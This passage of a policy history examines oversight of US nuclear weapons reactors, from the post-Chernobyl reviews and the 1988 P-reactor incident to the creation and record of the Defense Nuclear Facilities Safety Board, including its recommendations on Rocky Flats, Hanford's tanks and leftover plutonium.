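Outside advice had more effect after April 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. The N-reactor was the only American reactor that even superficially resembled it, because both used graphite to sustain the chain reaction. The N-reactor was also past its expected 20-year life. Energy Secretary John Herrington asked six experts, known as the Roddis panel, to examine it. Two suggested closing the reactor, and the other four wanted faster safety improvements. In January 1987 DOE shut it down for a $50 million upgrade.

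Herrington also asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the production reactors. Its panel of 16 experts reported in October 1987 that the reactors were not unstable in the way Chernobyl's had been. But they found large gaps in knowledge about how the reactors would behave in severe accidents that civilian plants were designed to withstand, such as a loss of cooling water. The reactors relied on filters instead of strong containment buildings, and the panel was unsure how much radioactivity the filters would stop. It described DOE's arrangement as a "loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors."

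DOE could get good advice and sometimes act on it. But Herrington chose when to ask for it, and he asked these experts only after a disaster abroad had alarmed the public. DOE resisted making outside review permanent. In 1986, when GAO recommended independent reviews of DOE's safety analyses, the department answered that another level of oversight would not provide "any additional assurances."

DOE preferred to rely on the internal safety office that Herrington had set up in September 1985. GAO had proposed such an office four years earlier, and DOE had at first disagreed. The office was an improvement because it put safety under its own assistant secretary. From 1981 to 1984, the official responsible for safety had also managed the country's petroleum reserves. Its inspectors also found real problems. In October 1986 they reported that reactor operators at Savannah River knew less about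 reactor physics than was normal in the industry, as a DOE task force had said in 1981. Du Pont provided some training, but in 1988 it was still planning a program comparable to the industry's.

In August 1988, an incident at Savannah River's P-reactor tested both the office and DOE's new advisory committee. To start a reactor, operators slowly withdraw rods that absorb neutrons until the chain reaction can sustain itself. An engineer predicts beforehand when this will happen. On August 7, the error in this prediction was 50 percent larger than any seen before at the site. The operators told their supervisor, but nobody resolved the discrepancy, and the operators kept raising the power. NRC guidelines would have required a commercial reactor to shut down over an unexplained discrepancy just over a third as large. The P-reactor eventually could not sustain its power, and the operators shut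 it down on August 9.

The discrepancy arose mainly because the engineer had not allowed for helium-3, which absorbs neutrons, and had left three control rods out of the calculation. The reactor had sat idle for four months with a large amount of tritium inside, some of which had decayed into helium-3. Du Pont gave DOE's local office an explanation on August 9, and the office approved a restart the same day. The head of its safety branch later told GAO that his group lacked the expertise to check the explanation. Six days after the approval, DOE learned that the discrepancy was about twice as large as it had thought.

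The internal safety office and the advisory committee were supposed to provide a second opinion, according to *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C., Raises Safety Concern* (Peach, 1988). The safety office had staff at the site, but the local manager did not invite them to the August 9 meeting, an omission he called an oversight. The chairman of the advisory committee heard about the problem from a newspaper reporter. The safety office then sent a technical team, which recommended shutting the reactor down, and Du Pont did so on August 17.

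Peach also told Congress that, contrary to press reports, the reactor had never been out of control and nobody had been in danger. The episode is therefore weak evidence that DOE's reactors were about to cause a disaster, but it helps show how the safeguards worked. The internal office had some influence once it knew the facts, but it depended on the people it oversaw to report them in time. The advisory committee was even weaker, because it had to coordinate any new inquiry with the Secretary of Energy, who did not have to respond to its recommendations.

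### Is the comparison fair?

The only meltdown of these years happened at Three Mile Island, a civilian plant with an outside regulator. This is weak evidence that the weapons reactors were safer, because there were far fewer of them. ERDA and later DOE had at most five production reactors running at once, or no more than 65 reactor-years between 1975 and 1987. By the 3/*n* rule, the absence of a meltdown in that time shows only that each reactor's annual chance of one was probably below about one in 22, and a risk near that limit would be appalling.

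DOE's defenders in Congress and the Reagan administration had a better argument, which was that critics were confusing pollution with accidents. They conceded that the weapons plants had badly mishandled their waste. GAO's *Department of Energy's Safety and Health Program at Uranium Enrichment Plants* (1980) partly supports them. The enrichment plants had a better injury record than the chemical industry, and workers' radiation doses were below the legal limits, but there had also been potentially serious accidents and numerous radioactive releases. In 1981 GAO again described DOE's record on injuries and radiation exposure as historically good.

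Some of the most alarming numbers, including those from Fernald, mainly concern pollution. Injury rates cannot show whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work. Savannah River could have had an excellent injury record in 1985 while running its reactors at too much power.

GAO found contaminated groundwater at eight of the nine weapons sites it examined, but much of the pollution was old, and it would be unfair to blame DOE for what the wartime bomb program and the AEC had put in the ground. Some bad practices continued or began later. Ohio's attorney general testified that for ten years from 1974, workers at a uranium enrichment complex got rid of about 50,000 gallons of contaminated waste oil by spreading it on the ground and mixing it into the soil. DOE's own research also found higher death rates from cancer and other diseases in twelve groups of radiation workers, but cancers can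 take decades to appear, so earlier exposures may have caused them.

Weapons plants were also harder to close than power plants. When the NRC closes a power plant, customers get their electricity from somewhere else. If a regulator had closed the Savannah River reactors during the weapons buildup of the early 1980s, the country would have had no new tritium, and the President and Congress would have been under great pressure to overrule the regulator. An outside regulator would therefore probably have achieved less at the weapons plants than the NRC did with utilities. The plants' record under environmental law gives this view some support. A federal court ruled in 1984 that hazardous waste law applied to a DOE weapons plant in Tennessee, but two years later GAO found that none of the nine sites it examined had final permits under that law.

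Critics of DOE also produced much of the evidence. Glenn and other members of Congress who wanted more oversight requested many of GAO's reports and called witnesses who knew about failures. But Crawford's committee consisted of DOE officials, and Herrington himself commissioned the Academy's study. According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994), DOE officials later acknowledged that safety had sometimes come second to weapons production.

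The biggest problem with comparing these plants to civilian reactors is probably their age. The government built its production reactors between 1943 and 1963, before modern safety standards existed, so they were likely to have more defects than most civilian reactors. But the NRC had old reactors too, and in 1977 it began a program to compare their designs with its current requirements. Eleven years later, DOE's contractor, Du Pont, was working on a similar analysis, using the NRC's experience as a guide. The reactors' age doesn't explain why DOE and Du Pont took so much longer to look for defects.

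The comparison is therefore better evidence of how quickly each side looked for and dealt with dangers than of how many people were hurt. It also cannot isolate the effect of the 1974 split, because civilian reactors had needed licenses since 1954 and the N-reactor went without containment while the AEC still ran both sides. The civilian side's advantage came from a combination of three things that the weapons plants lacked for nuclear safety: a separate regulator, a license that the regulator could refuse, and hearings where outsiders could ask questions.

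## Why did Congress create an adviser and not a regulator in 1988?

In 1986 DOE told GAO that another level of safety oversight would add nothing. By May 1987, Offenhauer reports, DOE had conceded "the need to institutionalize independent oversight" of its nuclear facilities. For the next sixteen months, Congress and the Reagan administration argued mostly about whether the new overseer should be able to compel DOE to act.

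DOE changed its mind partly because of Chernobyl, but it also had a practical reason. By late 1987 the N-reactor was shut, the Savannah River reactors were running at reduced power, and DOE wanted Congress to pay for rebuilding the weapons complex. People who distrusted DOE were unlikely to support this, so DOE needed an overseer that the public would believe, but it did not want one that could stop production.

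Congress was also in a better position to insist. The Democrats took control of the Senate in January 1987, and John Glenn, who had been investigating Fernald since 1985, became chairman of the Governmental Affairs Committee. He could hold hearings and write a bill, but the Armed Services Committee, under Sam Nunn of Georgia, claimed "exclusive jurisdiction" over the weapons plants. Glenn also sat on Armed Services, but in practice he needed Nunn's agreement.

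### The bills

Members of Congress proposed several kinds of overseer in 1987. The table compares the main bills with the law that Congress passed the next year.

| Proposal | Overseer | Main powers | If the overseer and DOE disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 783 | The NRC | Jurisdiction over the weapons plants | The NRC would presumably decide, as it does at civilian plants |
| H.R. 2047 | One administrator, chosen by the President and confirmed by the Senate | Suspend operations or construction; set limits on radioactive emissions | The administrator would decide |
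| S. 1085 (Glenn) | Three experts, chosen the same way, no more than two from one party | Investigate, subpoena and recommend | The President would review the Secretary's refusal to act on advice about preventing accidents |
| Law as passed | Five experts, chosen the same way, no more than three from one party | Investigate, subpoena and recommend | The Secretary decides and explains a refusal to Congress; the President decides if the threat is imminent or severe |

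Representative Norman Dicks of Washington, Hanford's home state, sponsored H.R. 2047. The administrator proposed in the bill could have suspended work after finding that DOE was not reasonably protecting public health and safety. The administrator would also have reported to Congress every three months on whether DOE was meeting the emission limits.

Glenn introduced S. 1085 on April 23, 1987. He repeatedly told other senators that his proposed board could not shut anything down and that its recommendations would not be binding. He wanted the board to check whether DOE followed its own safety standards, suggest better ones, investigate dangerous events and review the designs of new plants. The President's review, the bill's main source of pressure, became its most disputed provision.

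### Why the NRC did not want the plants

H.R. 783 would have given the weapons plants the kind of outside regulator that civilian reactors already had. Some environmental activists favored this, including Robert Alvarez and Dan Reicher of the Natural Resources Defense Council. The NRC opposed it.

The NRC told Congress that it lacked the resources, and that power reactors differed technically from DOE's reactors and factories. It had never been involved in weapons production, so it was also unprepared for some of the security problems the work would bring. A spokesman added that the NRC valued "the clear distinction between military and civilian uses of atomic energy" and did not want to compromise it.

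The technical objection was fair but not decisive, because the NRC could have hired experts on plutonium processing, and any new agency would have had to do the same from scratch. More money would have done less to resolve the spokesman's point about civilian and military uses, because the same commissioners would have had to judge power plants in open hearings and weapons plants partly in secret.

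The NRC was also a doubtful choice for restoring public trust. A House subcommittee found in 1986 that NRC and DOE officials had told their safety experts not to discuss Chernobyl with the press or compare it with American reactors. The NRC had asked the subcommittee to keep secret the details of 151 accidents at nuclear facilities in fourteen other countries. By the end of 1987, House Democrats were accusing the NRC of being too close to the companies it already regulated.

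### The case for an overseer with power

Supporters of a strong overseer argued that the government had already tried advice, and that officials had ignored good advice when it threatened production and faced no consequences. They cited the N-reactor's missing containment dome and the long-hidden Trumble report. Dicks and Representative Ron Wyden of Oregon said they wanted "real teeth" and not another "toothless tiger."

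This history is strong evidence against the kind of advice the government had been getting, but weaker evidence against advice in general. The agency had usually chosen its own advisers, it had no duty to answer them, and the public often never learned what they had said. If officials ignored the advice because the advisers could not give orders, an overseer would need a veto. But officials might have ignored it because nobody outside was watching, and fixing that would not require a veto.

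DOE preferred the second explanation. Salgado, its under secretary, argued that if an adviser published its recommendations and the Secretary had to reply by a deadline, public scrutiny would make him take them seriously. Glenn objected that much of what the board and DOE needed to discuss would be classified. The public could hardly put pressure on a Secretary over a danger it was not allowed to know about, so Glenn wanted someone with a security clearance and authority over the Secretary, most obviously the President, to review any recommendation the Secretary refused.

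### The case against a safety veto

The strongest argument against a veto was that a regulator could weaken existing weapons, as well as delay new ones, by closing the Savannah River reactors for long enough. The reactors produced tritium, and if production stopped for five years, the country would lose about a quarter of its supply to radioactive decay. Plutonium, with a half-life of 24,000 years, would hardly change in that time. The subcommittee hearings on Glenn's bill included warnings that the nation would be "unilaterally disarming."

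Defenders of DOE also thought that one official had to weigh safety against the need for weapons, and the Secretary answered to the President for both. An independent administrator would be blamed for an accident but not for a shortage of warheads, and so would have good reason to close a plant whenever in doubt.

Safety was also an argument against a veto. Many of the plants were old, and DOE had to choose between repairing them and saving the money for replacements. A regulator that judged each plant separately might order one expensive repair after another, keeping workers longer in buildings that DOE should have abandoned. The Armed Services Committee did not want an overseer to force the Secretary to choose between upgrading an old plant and closing it.

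The tritium argument was reasonable in 1987, when nobody knew how many weapons the country would keep. It later proved weaker than it looked, because the Cold War ended, arms agreements reduced the arsenal, and DOE could recover tritium from retired weapons instead of making more. The argument also never applied equally to every plant. Herrington said, "We are awash in plutonium," so closing a plutonium plant would have threatened the deterrent less than closing the only source of tritium.

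Congress could also have given an overseer the power to stop work and let the President overrule it. A President who thought the risk worth taking could have kept the country supplied with tritium, but would have had to take responsibility for that decision. Opponents of a veto had good reason to fear giving an overseer the final decision, but less reason to deny it any power to stop work.

Glenn's bill did not contain a veto, so the tritium argument did not directly apply, and the Armed Services Committee needed other reasons to weaken the bill.

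### GAO's five requirements

GAO did not insist on a particular kind of agency. It had said in 1986 that the overseer could be the NRC or a new review panel, as long as DOE did not fund it. GAO's *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1987), a summary of its October testimony, lists what the overseer would need:

- independence;
- technical expertise;
- the ability to review DOE's facilities as needed;
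- authority to require DOE to address its findings and recommendations;
- a system that gives the public access to those findings and recommendations.

The fourth requirement is ambiguous about whether the overseer must be a regulator. In its summary of testimony given that June under the same title, GAO described the requirement as clear authority to "force DOE to comply" with recommendations. DOE can address a recommendation by explaining why it disagrees, but it can comply only by carrying it out. An adviser could therefore satisfy the October wording, but only a regulator could satisfy the June wording.

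GAO probably did not change its mind between the two hearings. At both, it thought that Glenn's bill met the requirements, although Glenn's board could not give binding orders. A Senate report from that September quotes J. Dexter Peach, the GAO official who testified, using the milder word "address." GAO seems to have wanted an overseer that DOE could not ignore, but it did not settle how much power over DOE that would require.

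Most senators accepted the requirements for expertise, reviews and public access. DOE had wanted the Secretary to appoint the board's members, as he did with the advisory committee he set up in 1987, but few others supported this. GAO found that the 1987 committee did not meet its criteria. The remaining arguments were about how freely an independent board could choose its subjects and what would happen when the Secretary refused its advice.

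### How the Armed Services Committee changed Glenn's bill

The Governmental Affairs Committee approved Glenn's bill in August 1987. An Armed Services subcommittee, chaired by James Exon of Nebraska, then held five days of hearings on the part that would create the board. In November the full committee produced its own version and explained most of the changes in a report.

The committee first objected that Glenn's bill did not specify which risks mattered, and so could give a small leak of radioactive material the same standing as a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Even if the board's experts distinguished between the two, groups that wanted to close the weapons plants might sue to make the board use its full authority.

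The committee responded by limiting the board to what was needed for adequate protection, the standard the NRC already applied to civilian reactors. It "categorically" rejected the idea of zero risk. It wanted weapons plants to meet the same general level of safety as civilian ones, although the detailed rules could differ where the plants differed.

In 1987, a court ruled that the NRC could not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection, the legal minimum, requires. Congress did not apply that rule to the Board. Under the 1988 law, the Board recommends what it thinks is necessary for adequate protection, but it must consider whether its recommendations are technically and economically feasible. It could still recommend something very expensive.

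The committee also objected to the President's review. As it read the bill, the Secretary could not reject advice about preventing accidents unless the President agreed, so minor disputes might reach the White House. Glenn replied that he expected such disputes to be rare and meant the review for important ones. Others thought the review would turn the board and DOE into adversaries when they needed to work together on difficult technical problems. Congress kept the President's review only for imminent or severe threats.

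This was probably the most important change, because it removed the main deterrent to refusing advice. Under Glenn's bill, a Secretary who wanted to refuse serious advice would have had to persuade the President. The law ordinarily requires him only to explain his refusal to Congress, which can hold hearings or change his budget but may do nothing.

The committee's last major change was to keep environmental cleanup out of the Board's main work. It argued that federal and state officials already heavily regulated DOE's waste. The law did provide for this, but practice fell short, since GAO had found weapons sites that still lacked final hazardous waste permits. The committee accepted that an unintended release from a working plant was a safety problem. Congress later made clear that the Board could also examine waste stores, including the Hanford tanks, where an explosion would be a disaster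 for people and the environment.

The committee's version then stalled for several months. In 1988 Congress put a similar text into the annual defense authorization bill, which it gave final approval on September 28 and President Reagan signed the next day. The committee had repeatedly described the Board's purpose as assisting DOE, a change of emphasis that Nunn wanted. But much of Glenn's design survived, including the independent experts, subpoena power and public recommendations.

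Glenn also got a promise that Congress would revisit the question. In its fifth annual report, the Board had to recommend whether Congress should continue, end or change it, and could propose "some other independent oversight arrangement." This helped reassure senators who still thought the Board too weak.

The law passed just before public anger reached its height. In the last three months of the Reagan presidency, the *New York Times* published 85 articles on the weapons complex, 39 of them on the front page. In 1989 Representative David Skaggs of Colorado drafted an amendment that would have given the Board enforcement powers. That July, before the Board had opened, Glenn introduced a bill to modify some of its functions (U.S. Senate, 1989). If Congress had debated the law a year later, it might have created a stronger overseer.

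### Who sits on the Board and what they can demand

Under the current law, reproduced in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), the President appoints five civilians to the Board who are "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety," and the Senate must confirm them. No more than three may belong to the same party. A member may not work for DOE or have a significant financial relationship with it or its contractors.

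Members serve five-year terms that begin in different years, so that one President cannot ordinarily replace them all at once. Congress at first let members be reappointed without limit and stay until a successor arrived, but it tightened both rules in 2019, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. A member can now serve a second term only if the Senate confirmed them to their first term more than two years after that term began, and nobody can serve a third. Members must leave when their terms end unless that would leave the Board without its quorum of three. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that only one member remained on the Board, which had already lost its quorum.

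Glenn had intended that neither the Secretary nor the President could remove a Board member at will. The law gives members fixed terms, but unlike the NRC's law, it does not explicitly limit the grounds on which the President may remove them.

The Board has stronger powers to obtain information than to compel action. It can hold hearings, station its own inspectors at a plant, and subpoena witnesses and documents. If someone refuses, the Board can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The Board can also require the Secretary to provide regular reports, including classified ones. With these powers, it does not have to rely on the press to learn of a problem, as the chairman of DOE's advisory committee did in 1988 when a newspaper reporter told him that a reactor was in trouble.

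The Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the plants, their staff and their records. The original law said "ready access," which Congress later strengthened. The Secretary may withhold information from anyone who lacks the right clearance or does not need it for the job. If the Secretary refuses a written request, the refusal must be in writing, and both the Secretary and the Board must report such refusals to Congress twice a year. Contractors must cooperate only as far as their contracts require or they consent, so the Board's access partly depends on what DOE writes into its contracts.

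The Board reviews the design of each new weapons plant before construction, when mistakes are still cheap to fix, and checks on the work as it proceeds. But Congress specified that nothing the Board does or fails to do in these reviews may delay construction, so the Board can point out a mistake but cannot reject a design.

Congress also left some things outside the Board's reach:

- the safety of the weapons themselves, although the Board may see any information about them that it needs;
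- the Navy's reactor program;
- the transport of nuclear explosives and nuclear material;
- facilities that do no defense work;
- any facility owned by the United States Enrichment Corporation, which took over the government's uranium enrichment business in the 1990s;
- waste repositories that the NRC licenses.

### How a formal recommendation works

Board members can raise a problem with DOE by letter or in conversation, but a formal recommendation obliges the Secretary to respond. The table gives the current deadlines.

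| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Send a draft, with findings and supporting data | Board | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Comment on the draft | Secretary | 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees |
| Publish the final recommendation | Board | Promptly after the Secretary receives it |
| Send comments to the Board | Anyone | 30 days after publication |
| Accept or reject, in whole or in part, and publish the answer | Secretary | 45 days after publication; the Board may allow up to 45 more |
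| If the Secretary rejects any part, reaffirm or revise the recommendation | Board | None |
| Make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to Congress | Secretary | 30 days after hearing from the Board |
| Send the Board a plan for whatever the Secretary accepted | Secretary | 90 days after publishing the final decision; 45 more if he explains the delay to the Board and Congress |
| Carry out the plan | Secretary | One year after sending it, or explain the delay to Congress |

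Suppose the Board sends a draft on January 1 of a non-leap year. It can issue and publish the final recommendation on January 31. The Secretary must answer by March 17. If he accepts that day, he owes the Board a plan by June 15 and should finish carrying it out by June 15 of the next year. The whole process takes nearly eighteen months, even if everyone meets the ordinary deadlines.

A reluctant Secretary could take longer without breaking any rule. With an extension from the Board, he could wait until May 1 to reject the recommendation. If the Board reaffirmed it that day, he could take until May 31 to change his mind and until October 13 to send a plan. If he did not change his mind, the process would end with a published refusal and a report to Congress.

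DOE can accept a recommendation and still not carry it out. The Secretary can decide that the work is impracticable for budget reasons, or that it would affect his ability to supply the required number of weapons. He must then report this to the President and Congress, but he does not need the President's approval. Congress therefore left the choice between safety and production with DOE, as the Armed Services Committee wanted, but the reporting requirement made that choice harder to hide.

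The newest step is the draft, which Congress added in January 2013, so it does not appear in DNFSB's *Board Enabling Legislation*, an older text of the law. Before then, the Secretary first saw a recommendation in its final form. A draft lets DOE correct mistakes before the public sees them, which is useful when the facts are technical. But it also gives DOE a chance to argue privately for milder language, and it adds at least a month. The same law told the Board to assess risk specifically whenever it has enough data. It also put DOE's double role into the Board's own statute, in a mission statement that describes the Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the weapons plants.

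### Imminent or severe threats

The Board can skip most of these steps if it decides that a danger is imminent or severe. It then sends its recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy tells the President what he would do, and the President decides. The Board must then promptly tell the public and Congress what it recommended, leaving out anything classified. The President must promptly give Congress his decision and reasons.

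The Armed Services Committee gave the Savannah River reactors as an example of when the Board might use this procedure. If the Board had existed in 1986 and discovered that the reactors were running at too much power, it could have gone to the President without waiting for the Secretary to answer.

The emergency procedure preserves a small part of Glenn's plan. The Board decides for itself whether a threat qualifies, so the Secretary cannot keep a serious matter away from the President by calling it minor. But the President has no fixed deadline for deciding, and the Board cannot order a plant to stop even in an emergency.

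### The Rocky Flats recommendations

The original law had called for nominations within 180 days, or by late March 1989, but President George H. W. Bush did not make them until August, and the first members started work on October 18. Some of the Board's earliest formal recommendations concerned Rocky Flats, where workers made plutonium parts for warheads. DOE had stopped plutonium work there and wanted to restart it.

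Recommendation 91-1, the first of 1991, shows how the procedure worked in practice. It followed two 1990 recommendations, 90-2 and 90-5, that also affected the restart. The draft step did not yet exist, so the Secretary, James Watkins, received it in final form. The deadlines for the later steps were the same as today's. According to Offenhauer, secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the Board's first twenty years and wrote a plan for each, so the Board never had to reaffirm 91-1 after a refusal.

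Under the 1988 law, Watkins could then have restarted the plant whether or not the Board was satisfied with his plan. But in a defense law of December 5, 1991, Congress barred him from resuming plutonium work in any building at Rocky Flats until the Board determined, "to the satisfaction of the Board," that his response to all three recommendations adequately protected the public. The law named seven buildings and covered any others where workers handled plutonium. It gave the Board a regulator's power to veto a restart, but only at this plant.

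Congress also separated the need for the warheads from the safety of the plant. Rocky Flats could not resume making plutonium parts for one type of warhead until April 1, 1992, or 30 days after the secretaries of Defense and Energy certified that national security required it, whichever came later. The secretaries could not certify that the building where workers would make the parts was safe. In 1987, opponents of a veto had warned that it would endanger the deterrent. Four years later, with the Cold War ending and plutonium plentiful, Congress was willing to take that risk at Rocky Flats.

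## Has the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board made the plants safer?

The Board's supporters often point out that secretaries of energy accepted every formal recommendation it made in its first twenty years. DNFSB's *Annual Report to Congress* (1991) states that the Board made 35 recommendations in seven sets in 1990, and that Secretary Watkins accepted them all.

The Board's perfect acceptance record is weak evidence that the plants became safer, because accepting a recommendation takes little effort from a Secretary. A Secretary who refuses has to explain the decision to Congress, while one who accepts can send a plan and leave most of the work to a successor. The Board could also keep its record perfect by recommending only what it expected the Secretary to accept.

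DOE accepted the Board's Recommendation 93-6 but was slow to carry it out. In 1993 the Board warned that DOE was losing people who knew how to test nuclear weapons and take them apart, and that nobody had written down much of what they knew. The Secretary of Energy accepted the recommendation in February 1994, took an extra 45 days to write a plan, and sent it in July. The plan required DOE to report how many qualified people it had and how many more it needed, but its first report covered neither. According to DNFSB's fifth annual report, the work was still "substantially behind schedule" at the end of the year. Offenhauer quotes the Board as saying of its first five years that DOE agreed to act and then did not do so in time.

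More recent recommendations have also taken years. Recommendation 2019-1 concerned possible accidents at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. In January 2024 the Department of Energy reported that it had completed all 69 planned actions, and the Board closed the recommendation a year later, six years after issuing it. The Department of Energy (2026) also told Congress that Recommendation 2020-1, on the department's nuclear safety rules, was still unfinished. In 2012 the Board made a recommendation about the plutonium left in Building 235-F, an unused building at Savannah River. Workers did not start deactivating the building until July 2019 and finished in February 2023 (Department of Energy, *Safety at Savannah River Site Building 235-F*).

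A better test is what changed at each site and whether it would have changed without the Board. The second part is hard to judge because the United States stopped producing material for new weapons at the end of the Cold War, just as the Board was getting started.

### Restarting Savannah River and Rocky Flats

In its first recommendation, in February 1990, the Board asked DOE to decide what Savannah River's reactor operators needed to know before a restart, compare this with the NRC's requirements, and test every operator. Board members, staff and consultants then spent more than 300 hours watching the crews at work or in a simulator. Board member John Crawford, who had led DOE's critical review of its own reactors in 1981, said in 1991 that the crews' sense of responsibility was approaching what one normally finds in a Navy nuclear plant. Another member, Herbert Kouts, recalled that workers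 had at first asked why the Board was bothering them, since they had run a safe plant for years.

The Board also checked how much power the emergency cooling could handle, which DOE had been badly overconfident about in 1984. In December 1991 Watkins announced that the K-reactor would restart at 30 percent of its historical full power. The Board agreed that this was safe enough but said publicly that the evidence did not support going much higher.

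This is good evidence that the Board improved the training and the judgment about cooling. But the K-reactor ran only briefly in 1992 and never again. Shutting down the reactors reduced the danger far more than retraining their operators did, and DOE shut them down because the country needed less tritium.

At Rocky Flats, DOE estimated that about 62 pounds (28 kilograms) of plutonium dust had built up in the ventilation ducts. If enough plutonium collects in one place, it can start a chain reaction, called a criticality accident, that gives anyone nearby a dangerous dose of radiation. A DOE official said that on the most cautious assumptions, such an accident was impossible with less than 400 grams. The ducts held about seventy times that much. This does not mean an accident was likely, because the plutonium was spread out, but DOE had not finished locating it all. After the Board's recommendation,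 DOE inspected the ducts, rehearsed the cleanup on a mock-up and began removing the material.

The Board also objected when DOE reviewed the first building's readiness to restart before fixing its known safety problems. DOE repeated the review, finishing in January 1992. By then Congress had given the Board its temporary veto over restarts at Rocky Flats, so the Board's advisory powers only partly explain this success. The plant never went back to making warhead parts.

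### Hanford's tanks

Hanford's 177 waste tanks held more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste. Some of the older, single-walled steel tanks contained ferrocyanide, which can explode if the waste gets hot enough. Experts working for the Board visited in March 1990 and saw no imminent danger in those tanks. But their questions revealed that hydrogen was building up in some newer, double-walled tanks, which the Board thought might be a more serious problem.

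The Board asked DOE to monitor the older tanks continuously, install alarms, and plan what to do if an alarm went off. Watkins accepted this recommendation in May 1990 and sent a plan in August, which the Board found "insufficiently responsive." It issued a second recommendation in October, asking DOE to sample the tanks faster, and another in July 1993, because DOE still did not know enough about what was in them. The Board's chairman, John Conway, said that at the rate DOE was going, it would have taken a hundred years to find out. DOE accepted all three recommendations, so they would count as successes if acceptance were the measure.

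The lasting solution is to turn the waste into glass, and DOE has been building a plant at Hanford to do this. In 2010 a senior engineer, Walter Tamosaitis, was removed from the project after warning about the design of its mixing tanks. If waste is poorly mixed, plutonium can settle at the bottom of a tank and might start a chain reaction. The Board investigated and found that the project's managers had discouraged people from raising technical doubts. It published this finding in June 2011 in Recommendation 2011-1, which Energy Secretary Steven Chu accepted.

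It is hard to measure whether managers became more willing to hear bad news, but the design did change. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *GOP chair of nuclear safety agency secretly urges Trump to abolish it* (2017), the Board's warnings helped make the managers listen to the whistleblower and redesign key parts of the plant. The redesign was probably worth a long delay, because mixing tanks are very hard to repair once they hold radioactive waste.

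In 2025, Washington State allowed DOE to begin treating the first 3 million gallons of the less radioactive waste. No Hanford tank has exploded, but 35 years after the Board's first visit, most of the waste is still in the tanks.

### Leftover plutonium and fuel

The end of weapons production removed some hazards and created others. When the plants stopped in the late 1980s, managers expected to restart them soon, so workers left plutonium in pipes, tanks and temporary packaging. In 1995, Davis Hurt, a Board expert, estimated the amount at about 20,000 kilograms. In addition, 2,100 metric tons of used reactor fuel was corroding in pools of water. DOE had closed the Hanford plant that could have processed that site's fuel.

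The packaging became more dangerous with time. Plastic that touches plutonium breaks down and gives off hydrogen, which builds up pressure in a drum and can explode. Hurt described one drum that had blown up and contaminated two workers. In another incident, a worker drained plutonium solution into bottles and put them side by side, and there was almost enough of it to start a chain reaction.

Hurt said that when the Board's staff first raised these problems, DOE did not agree that all of them were severe or urgent. In May 1994 the Board issued Recommendation 94-1, asking DOE to stabilize the most dangerous material within two to three years and to store all its plutonium metal and oxide properly within about eight. DOE accepted the recommendation that August.

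By January 2000 DOE had dealt with many of the worst hazards. Workers had repackaged plutonium that was touching plastic, turned some plutonium solutions into more stable solids, and moved material into stronger containers. The Board said that DOE had accomplished "a great deal," but much of the work was late, and the Board had to issue another recommendation in 2000 to press for the rest. Two leak-prone pools at Hanford held fuel a few hundred yards from the Columbia River. DOE had planned to remove the fuel between 1997 and 1999, but workers did not finish until 2004.

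Recommendation 94-1 is probably the Board's best result, because it led to physical changes that reduced worsening dangers. DOE would presumably have acted eventually without the Board, perhaps after a fire or a bigger explosion, but it had not seen the urgency until the Board's staff pointed it out.

### Integrated Safety Management

By 1995 the Board had decided that DOE was slow partly because it handled safety in too many separate programs, with one for the public, another for workers and another for the environment. In Recommendation 95-2 it asked DOE to combine them. The result was Integrated Safety Management, under which anyone planning a job follows five steps:

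1. Define the work.
2. Analyze its hazards.
3. Choose controls for those hazards and put them in place.
4. Do the work within the controls.
5. Use what happened to improve the next job.

Before the 1976 explosion at Hanford, the contractor had not done the second step properly. Under the new system, DOE and its contractors also signed "authorization agreements," which worked somewhat like NRC licenses and made safety conditions binding contract terms. On paper, this was an improvement over the old safety orders, which contractors had treated only as goals. By late 1999 there were more than 100 such agreements.

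The number of agreements shows that DOE adopted the system, but not that workers followed it. In 2004 the Board told DOE that Integrated Safety Management was "failing to control work activities adequately" at Hanford's tanks, after a series of near misses and a worker's unexpected radiation exposure. The Board issued another recommendation that year, partly to revive the effort.

The Board's chairman, A. J. Eggenberger, still told Congress in 2009 that safety problems at the plants could "almost always" be traced to a failure to apply Integrated Safety Management. This claim is hard to test, because if every accident is blamed on someone not applying the system properly, no accident can show that the system itself is inadequate.

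### The debate over a regulator, 1995–2000

DOE's slow responses revived the argument that it needed a regulator. A 1994 bill would have had the NRC license new DOE weapons and research facilities, but it died in committee. In January 1995 Secretary Hazel O'Leary appointed a committee under John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, to study the question. In December the committee reported that outsiders should regulate essentially all safety at DOE's nuclear sites, because people would not trust an agency that both ran the plants and regulated them. It was less sure whether the regulator should be the NRC or a larger, restructured Board. It thought either could do the job, but neither was ready.

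O'Leary agreed, and in December 1996 DOE chose the NRC, which would take over during a ten-year transition. DOE, the agency promoting the nuclear programs, was now asking for a regulator it had successfully opposed ten years earlier.

Her successor, Federico Peña, first wanted a two-year trial in which the NRC would simulate regulating a few DOE sites: the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California and selected facilities at Oak Ridge and Savannah River. GAO objected in 1998 that these sites included no reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated buildings. The trial could therefore test the NRC's ability to regulate a fairly ordinary laboratory, but not the plants that had started the debate. Afterward, the NRC thought regulation was practical, while DOE, by then under Bill Richardson, doubted that the benefits would justify the cost.

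The Board was among the strongest opponents of an outside regulator for DOE. Its member Joseph DiNunno had served on Ahearne's committee and dissented. He argued that DOE's problems were technical, such as unstable waste and contaminated buildings, and that a regulator would lead to lawsuits rather than solve them. He also pointed out that DOE no longer fully regulated itself, since other agencies regulated its hazardous waste and some of its radioactive releases. Conway said DOE already acted as a regulator of its contractors and could shut down their work.

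Conway also compared costs. He cited estimates that the NRC would need 1,100 to 1,600 more employees and $150 million to $200 million a year, while the Board cost about $17 million. The comparison is not quite fair, because a regulator would do much more than the Board. It would have to review applications, write binding rules and enforce them.

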